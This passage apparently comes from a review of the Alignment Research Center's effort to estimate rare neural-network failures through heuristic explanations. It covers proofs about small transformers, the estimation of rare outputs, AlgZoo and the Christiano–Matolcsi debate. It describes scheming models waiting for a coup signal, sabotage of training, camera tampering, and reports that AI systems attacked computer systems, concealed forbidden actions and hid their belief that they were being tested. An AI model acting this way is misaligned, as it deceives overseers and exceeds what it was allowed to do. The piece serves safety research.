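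A proof of accuracy here is a calculation that always returns a figure no higher than the network's true accuracy. The simplest one runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one uses a property of one-layer attention: the network is right on the input 10, 20, 40, 30 if it is right on both the simpler inputs made from 40, 30 and 10 and those made from 40, 30 and 20. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three distinct numbers. Still shorter proofs avoid checking every set of three by replacing parts of the network with simple approximations and assuming the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

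| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with up to three distinct numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every set of three | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Approximate the direct path from the last input to the output, with a crude bound on the rest | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

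Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, though understanding the network improved this trade-off. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were stronger for networks whose attention came closer to depending on size alone, because approximating it that way left less out.

The guarantees become very weak because small errors add up. Attention depends on the product of four matrices, in which the pattern "attend to larger numbers" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. The rest looks like noise. A proof can save time by approximating each matrix separately, but it then has to allow for the four leftover errors combining in the most damaging way. In one case described in slides from the Topos Institute (2024), the entries in any row of the leftover noise differ by at most 1.8, but bounding the noise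 one matrix at a time gives 97, which is too loose to be useful. Multiplying the matrices out gives the correct figure, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that multiplication.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they learned nothing new about the networks from the proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a more modest use for the method, which is to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means. A good explanation should yield a tight guarantee with little computation.

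### Estimating errors instead of bounding them

ARC sees these collapsing guarantees as an example of its objection to proofs, which is that it is often very hard to prove that something has no structure. Nobody can prove, for example, that a tenth of the digits of π are 0s, though a tenth is the obvious estimate. The errors in a network pose the same problem. If a calculation has 100 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, a proof has to allow for the worst case, a total error of 1. A heuristic argument can start by treating the errors as independent, in which case the total is typically about 0.1.

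In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied this idea to the same task. He estimated a network's "soft accuracy", the average probability it gives to the correct answer, on inputs with no repeated numbers. According to the Alignment Research Center, his argument roughly follows the proof about three distinct numbers but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. His estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

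This is an advantage, but a limited one. Unlike a valid lower bound, an estimate can be too high if the argument has missed something. Wu also relied on people having already worked out how the network finds the largest number. He found it confusing to separate the estimator from the explanation, so he treated them as one object. His result therefore leaves open whether a general estimator could use an explanation of a network it was not built for.

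In 2024, ARC hoped to automate the search for explanations. It would start with a generic explanation containing adjustable numbers, perhaps a second network that models the original network's activations. Gradient descent would adjust those numbers to reduce the total surprise, ideally while the original network was still training.

### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) moved from estimating accuracy to low probability estimation. The experiments used three small language models with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. Given a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), each model picks the most likely next token from a vocabulary of 48,262. The task was to estimate how often a model would pick a particular token when the input was random.

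The inputs came in eight kinds and were 21 to 34 tokens long. The kinds included strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python ending in a colon, random English words, random Spanish tokens, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capitals and punctuation. The tokens in an input were independent of each other, so the inputs were mostly gibberish.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per case with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always miss the target token and estimate its probability as zero.

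#### Activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton call the method closest to ARC's ideas Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). It relies on the presumption of independence and works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs. For each one, record the 512 activations from which the model's last matrix calculates a score for every token.
2. Rescale these activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction.
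3. Find the smallest departure from the average that would make the model pick the target token, and note its direction.
4. Split each recorded set of activations into two parts, one along that direction and one containing everything else.
5. Combine every first part with every second part, including parts from different inputs. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations.
6. Estimate the probability as the fraction of these for which the model would pick the target token.

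Sorting the first parts makes it possible to count the successes without going through all 4.3 billion combinations.

Recombining the two parts helps most when they contribute equally to the outcome. In an idealised Gaussian case, a one-in-a-billion event then takes about 32,000 runs to detect instead of a billion. If the outcome depends on only one part, recombining doesn't help. The method also requires the two parts to be independent, but the rescaling ensures only that they are uncorrelated. If large values of one part tend to occur with unusual values of the other, the artificial activations will include combinations that the model never produces, or produces at a different rate.

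A simpler form of activation extrapolation models the gap between the target token's score and the highest score as Gaussian. It estimates the mean and standard deviation from samples, then extrapolates to the point where the gap closes.

#### Importance sampling

The competing approach searches for inputs that produce the rare output. It samples from an altered distribution in which such inputs are more common, then corrects for the alteration. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution as under the original counts as a thousandth of a success each time it produces the target token.

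Wu and Hilton tested two versions. The first uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score, and makes tokens that raise it more common. It treats every position separately, so it may miss a rule such as "the last two tokens must match". The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score together. Wu and Hilton adapted the second version from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a language model's safety training.

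#### Scores

The score for an estimate q of a true probability p was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better and a perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero would score infinity, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. They represented ordinary sampling by the best single constant, because sampling could rarely distinguish one target from another.

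| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD beat ordinary sampling but lost to both kinds of importance sampling at every size. Out of 24 combinations of model and input type, it scored best on only one, Spanish tokens in the one-layer model. Its advantage over the constant shrank from 32% with one layer to 18% with four. On hexadecimal strings in the four-layer model, it was hardly better than the constant.

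With many more samples, QLD improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. Wu and Hilton concluded that the main problem was the assumption that the two parts are independent. In ARC's terms, the estimator needed an argument about how the parts are related, but QLD cannot take one as input.

#### A different way of scoring

The fitted formula matters to the comparison because nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they could score the raw estimates. Importance sampling often found no successful inputs for the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD avoided these zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

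They also introduced a method that works with the same kind of activations but approaches the rare event in stages. For example, it can estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event as nine successive one-in-ten steps. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models. On the two-layer model, it tied with QLD, the strongest earlier method there. When underestimates counted for much more, QLD beat the new method because QLD tended to overestimate.

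Importance sampling's lead in the original study therefore depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored it. But the new results are not much more favorable to heuristic explanations. The staged method also learns the distribution of activations from samples and makes an independence assumption, and it can explore activations that no text would produce. The comparison is also unreliable for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its "true" probability is uncertain by about half.

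### Two readings of the result

Wu and Hilton give two reasons to continue with activation extrapolation. The first is that importance sampling works only if someone can find an input that produces the rare output. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. No computer can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the outputs behave as if they were random.

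The second reason concerns ARC's plan to make failures rarer by training a model to lower their estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which developers already do: they find inputs that cause the failure and train on them. An estimate that does not depend on finding such inputs could offer a new way to train against failures that nobody has managed to trigger.

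David Matolcsi, who contributed theory to this work while at ARC, likes the paper but writes that it "ultimately presents a negative result for our methods". He calls QLD a very simple method, only vaguely based on the presumption of independence and far from what ARC needs. As an example, he asks how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words, to write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". The model could reach that ending through so many unlikely stories that he cannot see how anyone would add up their probabilities.

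Another of his examples does not depend on the length of the output. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, they do so in two of every 10,000. The true rate depends on how often people write prompts that combine these properties, which the model's weights may not reflect.

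ARC answered that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows". Matolcsi spent a year at ARC without finding out exactly what this meant. If it means the probability a scheming model assigns to seeing the signal it is waiting for to stage a coup, he thinks extracting this number is more or less the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He is more hopeful about using rough estimates as a training signal, with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind.

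Both readings fit the data, because the experiment was a weak test of ARC's programme. QLD models the activations by running the network, and it uses the weights only in the last step, which turns activations into scores. It does not explain how the earlier layers produce the activations, so it would not count as mechanistic estimation under Michael Winer's strict rule. Its failure shows that independence is a poor default for these activations, but it is not evidence against a method that could derive the missing relationship from the weights. Nobody has such a method for these models. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the tests were also easier than the real problem, because the input tokens were independent and the rare event was a single token, which developers could filter out.

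### Networks that find the second-largest number

Researchers have had to use far smaller networks to get a full explanation from the weights. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC and its collaborators have spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The inputs are independent draws from a standard Gaussian.

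ARC counts an explanation as adequate only if it leads to a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. The more practical of two standards for this estimate is that it should be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The stricter standard, which ARC calls full understanding, is that the total surprise, as measured by surprise accounting, should be no larger than the amount of selection that training applied.

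#### 10 parameters

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has two neurons and takes two numbers as input. It has to find the position of the second-largest number, which in this case is the smaller one. In a hand-built version, after processing both numbers, the first neuron holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or 0 if it does not. The other neuron holds the reverse. For the inputs 3 and 1, the neurons end at 0 and 2, and the output weights turn these values into a higher score for the second position, where the smaller number is.

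The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly off. The difference between its two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the input plane. In four regions, checking which coefficient is larger is enough. In the other two, the coefficients need to be equal but match only to within about one part in 2,048. The network should therefore be wrong on about one input in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

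The method took only a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. The total surprise is about 40 bits, and ARC is fairly comfortable calling this full understanding. But the method amounts to checking every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the network. In a much deeper network, listing the regions would take more bits than the weights.

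#### 32 parameters

The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together instead of checking each one separately. Their two estimates of the network's accuracy used different amounts of computation and were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network but is less sure than it was about the first. The analysis was good enough to help build a better version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

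#### 432 parameters

The largest network that ARC has studied closely has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions for the researchers to check, even using symmetries, so they looked for neurons whose function they could recognise.

They found two that together keep track of the largest number so far. One holds the largest number before the latest input, and the other holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds it. If the sequence begins 2, 5, 3, the pair holds 0 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 5 and 0. The sum is always the largest number seen. (If every number so far is negative, the sum is 0.)

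Three more neurons use these two to compute the largest number with one particular input left out. This is useful because leaving out an input changes the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. In the sequence 5, 9, 7, for example, leaving out 9 gives 7, while leaving out 5 or 7 still gives 9. The researchers extended this idea to all ten positions to build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time.

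The explanation breaks down for most of the other 11 neurons, whose dense connections do not separate into small groups. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network, so understanding the hand-built network does not explain the trained one. Even the five neurons with known functions perform them only approximately, and the researchers had no explanation of how the errors affect the final answer. These errors matter more as the neurons' functions become more complicated. The same kind of error ruined the short proofs about finding the largest number.

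As a result, the researchers can describe part of what the network does but cannot derive its 95.3% accuracy from its weights with as little computation as sampling needs. Sampling is hard to beat because 1,000 random sequences are enough to measure the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network or on most of the larger ones in the collection. It has posed the 432-parameter network as a public challenge, and it suggests testing any method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights to rule out a lucky guess.

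### Where full explanation stops

The largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next larger network it seriously tried to understand has 432, and that attempt failed. The limit is somewhere between these sizes, at least for this task and for analysis done mostly by hand.

These networks are hard to explain for reasons other than their size. ARC's estimates beat sampling on random networks with more than 100,000 weights, which have no learned structure to explain. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers have about 20 times as many weights as the 432-parameter network, yet people found a simple description of them that supports a guarantee of 95% accuracy. Most of their attention follows a single pattern. But that description isn't a full explanation in ARC's sense either. By Gross and colleagues' measure, even their most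 economical proofs left about 4,000 numbers unexplained.

The failure at 432 parameters doesn't show that the network has no explanation. An explanation meant for a machine could work where people have failed to find one, since it wouldn't need to consist of neurons with recognisable functions. ARC regards its work on these networks as a warm-up for an algorithm that would find explanations automatically. It expects that the algorithm would have to combine the search for features with the region-by-region checks that worked on the smaller networks.

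But the failure does weaken the case that explanations will be available for much larger networks. ARC also failed to match sampling, which it generally considers easier, so an overly strict standard of understanding does not explain the failure. The task is also not unusually difficult. Language models can easily perform it, and ARC concludes that understanding networks like these is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. Most of ARC's published work since then has been about random networks, which cannot test whether an algorithm can find structure created by training.

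## The debate over large trained networks

Nobody has found a heuristic explanation of a large trained network, and ARC failed to explain even a network with 432 parameters. For networks with billions or trillions of parameters, the debate is mostly about how much computation it would take to find an explanation, and in particular whether it would take much more than training the network did.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano bets on two claims. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it was.

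Christiano compares neural networks with other computations that surprise people, such as simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of the table, or a search algorithm succeeding 99% of the time when the calculation predicted 1%. In essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the computation well enough for calculation and experiment to roughly agree. But when OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 solves most of a set of randomly generated maths problems, nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how it works. He thinks the only difference is that the network is far more complicated.

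The history of mathematics is weaker evidence for his bet about the effort needed to find explanations. Mathematicians both found and explained their phenomena by hand. Gradient descent finds the behaviours of neural networks, but nobody has yet got it to find explanations for them. Mathematicians' record of explaining phenomena may also look better than it should, because people prefer to study what they have some hope of explaining.

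### Learning the explanation alongside the network

In Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano originally argued that finding explanations is tractable by comparing the size of an explanation with the size of the model. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in its output. If 175 billion parameters are enough to write down an explanation of that correlation, the search for the explanation is no larger than the search that produced the model. Given a formal definition of an explanation and a quick way to score one, a computer could run both searches in parallel.

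The argument is simplest for blind search. Suppose training tried random settings of the weights until one worked. Finding a particular setting of k bits would take about 2^k attempts, and finding an explanation of at most k bits would take no more attempts than that.

Local search tries small random changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. If one change in a million helps, each successful step represents about 20 bits of selection. For the argument to hold, a revision of no more than 20 bits must turn a good explanation of the old network into a good explanation of the new one at every step. But a small change to the weights might require a large revision, for example if it switches the network from one procedure to another. Real training uses gradient descent, which is harder to analyse, but Christiano thought an argument that worked for local search would very plausibly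 extend to it.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center turned this idea into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Its main version states only that a good explanation exists, which is of little use unless the explanation can be found. The "train and explain" version adds an explaining algorithm, E, to the training algorithm, T. Both start from the same random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the choice of training data. From this seed, T produces a network and E produces an explanation that lets the estimator match sampling. E may take at most a constant multiple of T's running time. It is supposed to follow the training and add to the explanation as structure appears in the weights.

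The seed and the training code don't count as the explanation, even though they determine the network completely, because an estimator with time for only a thousand runs of the network cannot repeat the training. E has to do the slow computation in advance and output something the estimator can use quickly.

If E took exactly as long as T, training would require twice as much compute. ARC considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. But the conjecture limits the estimator's error only on average over seeds. If one training run in a thousand produced a schemer, the squared error on that run could be up to a thousand times the permitted average.

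### Gliders in the Game of Life

Christiano found a counterexample to the claim that explanations are never larger than the models they explain. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in the game might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which could take more bits to describe than the rules. In the game with two sensors, for example, gliders explain why the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first, but gliders are not part of the rules. A search that adjusted the explanation only while it was learning the rules would not have enough information to specify the pattern.

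He answers by counting the computation used to run the model as well as the computation used to find it. Gliders can produce a large correlation only if they appear often, and they appear often only because the model simulates so many random cells. A glider with a border of empty cells fills a 5-by-5 square. If each cell is equally likely to be on or off, a given square has about a 1 in 34 million chance of containing a particular glider. A model that simulates a billion such squares will contain about 30 of these gliders, and a search that examines a billion squares should find about as many.

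This works for patterns that often matter, but not for a mechanism that rarely operates in training and becomes common later, because a search on the same budget might never find it. That may be harmless for anomaly detection, since the ε rule flags any input that depends on a mechanism missing from the explanation. It is more serious for low probability estimation, where the missing mechanism may be the one that causes the catastrophe.

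In 2022, Christiano had neither a strong argument that finding explanations is always tractable nor a compelling counterexample. He thought this was closely related to the more basic question of whether an efficient algorithm can distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that tamper with the sensors. If none can, even perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations would not be enough to train a reporter. He suspected that an argument that this distinction is tractable would probably also show that finding explanations is tractable. But distinguishing can be much easier than explaining. For example, image classifiers reliably tell cats from dogs, although nobody can fully explain how they do it.

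### "Barack" and "Obama"

David Matolcsi's biggest worry about finding explanations is that some facts a network learns can't be explained from its weights. GPT-2, an early language model, predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because a man named Barack Obama became president. None of the history behind that is in the weights, so an explanation of the network has to take the link between the two words as a given empirical regularity.

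It is hard to decide which empirical regularities an explanation may take as given. If one of them were that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, the explanation would be useless against a scheming model. Matolcsi noticed that ARC often postponed its hardest questions until it had dealt with empirical regularities, and he came to think that the project was most likely to fail on this point.

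Christiano replied to him in 2026, after returning to ARC. He wrote that in 2025 ARC had expected to treat even some logical facts as inexplicable, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. He agreed that this was frightening, because someone who accepts the queen's value without explanation has no clear reason to demand an explanation for the model's honesty. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system and to rely on observation only for facts about an unknown input distribution. Christiano gives the example of a chess network that is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent once it loses its queen. An estimator should derive that figure from the computation more accurately than one could by playing out a number of games.

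For networks trained on real data, he proposes to learn facts about the data, take them as given, and derive the network's behaviour from them. The facts should be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" can be represented with a tiny set of parameters, whereas "Model M always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated as M itself. The data could in theory have that second property, if someone drew inputs at random and discarded those on which M misbehaved, but no reasonable learning method would settle on that hypothesis.

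Some data consist of brute facts. The values of a random function, for example, have no simpler description than the values themselves. But Christiano thinks that any model capable of dangerous misalignment must contain machinery for planning, memory and inference, and that its behaviour should follow from that machinery and a smaller set of facts about the data.

This meets Matolcsi's objection for purely computational systems. It draws a definite line, so ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling the unexplained behaviour an empirical regularity. For language models, it replaces the line with a preference for simple facts, and nobody has yet turned that preference into a tested scoring rule.

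ARC also can't limit itself to the easier case, in which there are no empirical regularities to explain. An ARC researcher who answered Matolcsi in 2025 hoped at first to do so, but later conceded that any realistic application has to deal with these regularities, because any dangerous model will have learned from real data. One reader suggested using a second neural network to generate the inputs from random numbers, which would make the whole problem computational. The difficulty would remain, because the second network would also have to learn from real data, and the explanation would have to cover that network too.

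### Apples and the Moon

Matolcsi called another problem capacity allocation. Under the plan he knew of, a loss function would measure the quality of an explanation, and the search for one would use a fixed amount of computation, perhaps some percentage of the amount used in training. The search would have to devote that computation to the parts of the network where deception could be hidden.

Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has learned no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. A search for the best explanation might therefore use its computation to rediscover Newton's theory, even though the model does not use that theory. There is no limit to how much computation such a search could require, and it might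 run out before it found anything relevant to deception.

Matolcsi did not think it would help to explain only the model's thinking and ignore its knowledge of the world. The two are probably hard to separate, and the model's thinking may be as full of unexplained quirks as human psychology. Some of its knowledge may also matter, because estimating how often a scheming model will see the signal it is waiting for may require explaining what it expects to encounter after its release.

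ARC had considered starting from a slow but reliable catastrophe detector and working backwards to find the parts of the model that affect the detector's output. That would give the search a clear target, but according to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for tracing the output back through the detector.

One commenter replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells gradient descent to memorise Obama's name but derive facts about falling fruit from something more general. A workable division between memorised and derived facts emerges as gradient descent lowers the loss. A search for explanations that closely followed training might produce the same division, and would then treat deception as a brute fact only if training had done so.

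Someone else in the discussion was unconvinced. Training can succeed by finding simple solutions that perform well, but an explanation has to account for scheming even if it doesn't improve performance or make the model simpler. The explanation also has to leave out all the other details that don't affect performance.

Christiano's 2026 reply largely removes the need to choose which parts of a network deserve explaining. Because ARC's estimators now have a computing budget, one explanation about as large as the network is supposed to capture all the learned structure. But that explanation has to be complete, which Christiano accepts makes the agenda look much more ambitious and shifts the difficulty to its earlier steps.

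But the examples of apples and the Moon involve facts about the world, and he says a capacity question remains for such facts. He proposes learning whatever facts about the environment are needed to predict the network's loss. Gradient descent trained the network by lowering that loss, so these facts should include at least everything the network could have learned about its environment.

This does not entirely remove the incentive to rediscover gravity, because a preference for simple facts still favours one law over two separate observations. Missing the law would matter little, though, since the explanation would just list both observations and be slightly longer. Matolcsi's worry applies if the search keeps using a lot of compute to look for the law. A search that learned from the same data by similar methods might stop at roughly the point where the model did, but nobody has tested this.

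### Tools and missing correlations

A model's success can also depend on things outside it. If it writes Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the Python interpreter works. If it uses a search engine or talks to people, the explanation has to cover what is on the internet or how people behave.

ARC told Matolcsi that the explanation only had to contain as much information about these things as the model does. He could not reconcile this with ARC's other requirement, that the explanation show why the model actually succeeds and not merely why it predicts that it will.

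Christiano's reply still aims to explain actual success, but adds facts about the environment to the explanation, such as the fact that typing an expression into the calculator gives an accurate result. The system would learn these facts from observation, in the flexible form machine learning already uses, and would score them by how well they predict intermediate quantities in the computation. The model's knowledge then sets a minimum for how much the system must learn about the environment, but no longer determines what the system explains.

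This resolves the contradiction, but the learning still has to be done. Christiano says the area has received less attention than the other questions, though he feels fairly good about it. If ARC fails, he expects it will probably also fail to explain networks in well-defined computational settings, such as a Python interpreter.

Matolcsi's example of prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind is harder, because the important correlation is in the data and may not appear in the weights or the sample. Each property occurs in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If all three occur together in one prompt per million, that is 125,000 times the rate that independence implies, but a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing such a prompt. Neither Christiano's simple facts nor a larger explanation of the network would reveal the correlation.

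Michael Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, suggests a partial remedy of assuming a general form for the input distribution and using the samples to fill in its details. His simplest case is a Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the task is to estimate how often an input exceeds 3. With 10,000 samples, counting the inputs above 3 typically gives an error of about 27%. Estimating the mean from the samples and then calculating the probability from the Gaussian gives an error of about 3%.

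The improvement depends on assuming that the inputs are Gaussian, and nobody knows what distribution describes the questions people type into a chatbot. Winer suggests that a Gaussian passed through a generative network with random weights might be a suitable starting assumption. He reports that ARC has spent very little time on these problems, but that in recent months they have become a series of bounded technical questions.

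### Explanations that rely on goals

Matolcsi expects to find food in the shop in the morning because the staff are fairly competent and their job is to stock the shelves, though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how it gets there. He sees no other way to explain events concisely in a world full of agents, and he expects formal explanations of an AI's results to contain similar steps.

An explanation that relies too much on the AI's goals would be useless. "The AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very competent" explains the picture equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or designs another AI, since they may also reach the goal by illegitimate means. Matolcsi never found out how far ARC would let an explanation rely on goals.

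Christiano agreed with him that an AI building a successor will be uncertain whether the successor is aligned, just as human developers are, and did not guarantee that the AI would solve this problem. ARC would try to help AIs doing alignment research the same way it helps human researchers, by developing good alignment techniques for them to use.

This concession covers successors but barely covers hired people. Their behaviour would presumably count as a fact about the environment, but "people usually do what we pay them to do" is true both of guards and of a crew hired to tamper with cameras, so a detector would still have to distinguish the two.

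### The plan in 2026

Winer describes the plan that ARC hopes to follow for a powerful model:

1. Watch the training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, such as a coup or the sabotage of a later model's training.
4. Train the model to lower the estimate until it is acceptably small.

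ARC has working estimators for some wide, shallow random networks. According to Winer, the most neglected part of the agenda is defining which outcomes to avoid or encourage. The definition has to distinguish an AI that makes the world better from one that only persuades its user that the world is better. This is the same problem as the one with the diamond and the camera.

The plan also requires work on the explanation to start when training starts. Language models first learn to predict text, and this phase probably still uses most of the computation in training. The explanation therefore has to begin before anyone knows which later behaviours it will need to cover. Matolcsi found this daunting but accepted that it might be possible in theory, since the abilities a model acquires in this phase are themselves general enough to adapt to many tasks. As he understood ARC's position, the plan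 could fail entirely if a developer keeps adapting an old model whose training nobody watched, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

#### Turning structure into advice

Winer's guess that advice should be some form of compression draws on two ways of measuring the complexity of a string of bits. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For a random string of a million bits, that length is about a million bits, but the sentence "it's random" covers everything important about the string.

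Sophistication measures only the structured part of a string's description. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string looks typical. If every second bit of a million-bit string is 0 and the others are random, its Kolmogorov complexity is about 500,000 bits, but its sophistication is very small, because a short program can specify the set of strings with that pattern.

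For a neural network, the corresponding aim is to describe a family of networks in which the trained one is typical. An estimator that works well on average over that family should then work on the trained network. Winer describes this as turning a worst-case problem into an average-case one, the kind ARC has had some success with.

Suppose training produced a network whose third layer is an exact copy of its first. An estimator that treats the layers as independent might be badly wrong. The advice "layer three repeats layer one" takes hardly any bits and places the network in a family of otherwise random networks with that repetition. Inventing an estimator for that family can still be difficult. Recurrent networks, for example, repeat their weights at every step, and ARC has not solved them even when the weights are random.

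Computation time also matters, because the shortest description may be too slow to use, as in Winer's example of AlphaZero. He reports that some measure of complexity with a limit on computation seems to be involved when mechanistic estimators fail, though he presents this as a pattern ARC has noticed, not a theorem.

Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and researchers worked out the explanations of the 10-parameter and 32-parameter networks largely by hand. The second step of the plan therefore has no example, even a small one, of a general method that detects learned structure and gives it to an estimator. Christiano's replies make this step more important because they require the explanation to capture everything the network learned.

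#### Estimates of success

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations automatically, handling real-world data, and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks the current bet is specific enough that, if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

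Matolcsi put the chance at roughly zero in 2025, before many of these changes. His former colleagues usually said 10–20%. He compared the agenda to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another laid the road in New York. He thought some useful technique might emerge along the way, even if the agenda was never completed.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

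The closest practical comparison is with mechanistic interpretability. For years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by separating them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team has now turned to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

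Some of the team's reasons are about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into text. One copy of a language model describes a set of activations in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When the researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so.

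Training does not directly reward these descriptions for being faithful to the model's computation, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. The descriptions also serve a different purpose from heuristic explanations. A description of the activations on one input may help someone investigate that input, but it does not estimate how often the model will fail on untested inputs.

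A year earlier, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now tries to solve practical safety problems directly and measures its progress with experiments.

These decisions bear on ARC's programme because it shares a central difficulty with mechanistic interpretability. Christiano wrote in 2022 that obstacles to his plan would probably hinder mechanistic interpretability too, since both have to find the structure in a trained network. He still considers the most ambitious interpretability work similar to ARC's agenda, though he thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to succeed. Teams inside two leading AI companies could study large models directly, so if they found complete accounts too hard, that is some evidence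 against his bet about the resources needed.

The evidence is limited because these teams wanted explanations that people could read, and a complete explanation might exist in a form that only a program could use. The teams had urgent reasons to change direction even if complete explanations were achievable in the longer run. They also did not try the automated search that ARC has in mind, which nobody can run until ARC defines what the search should look for.

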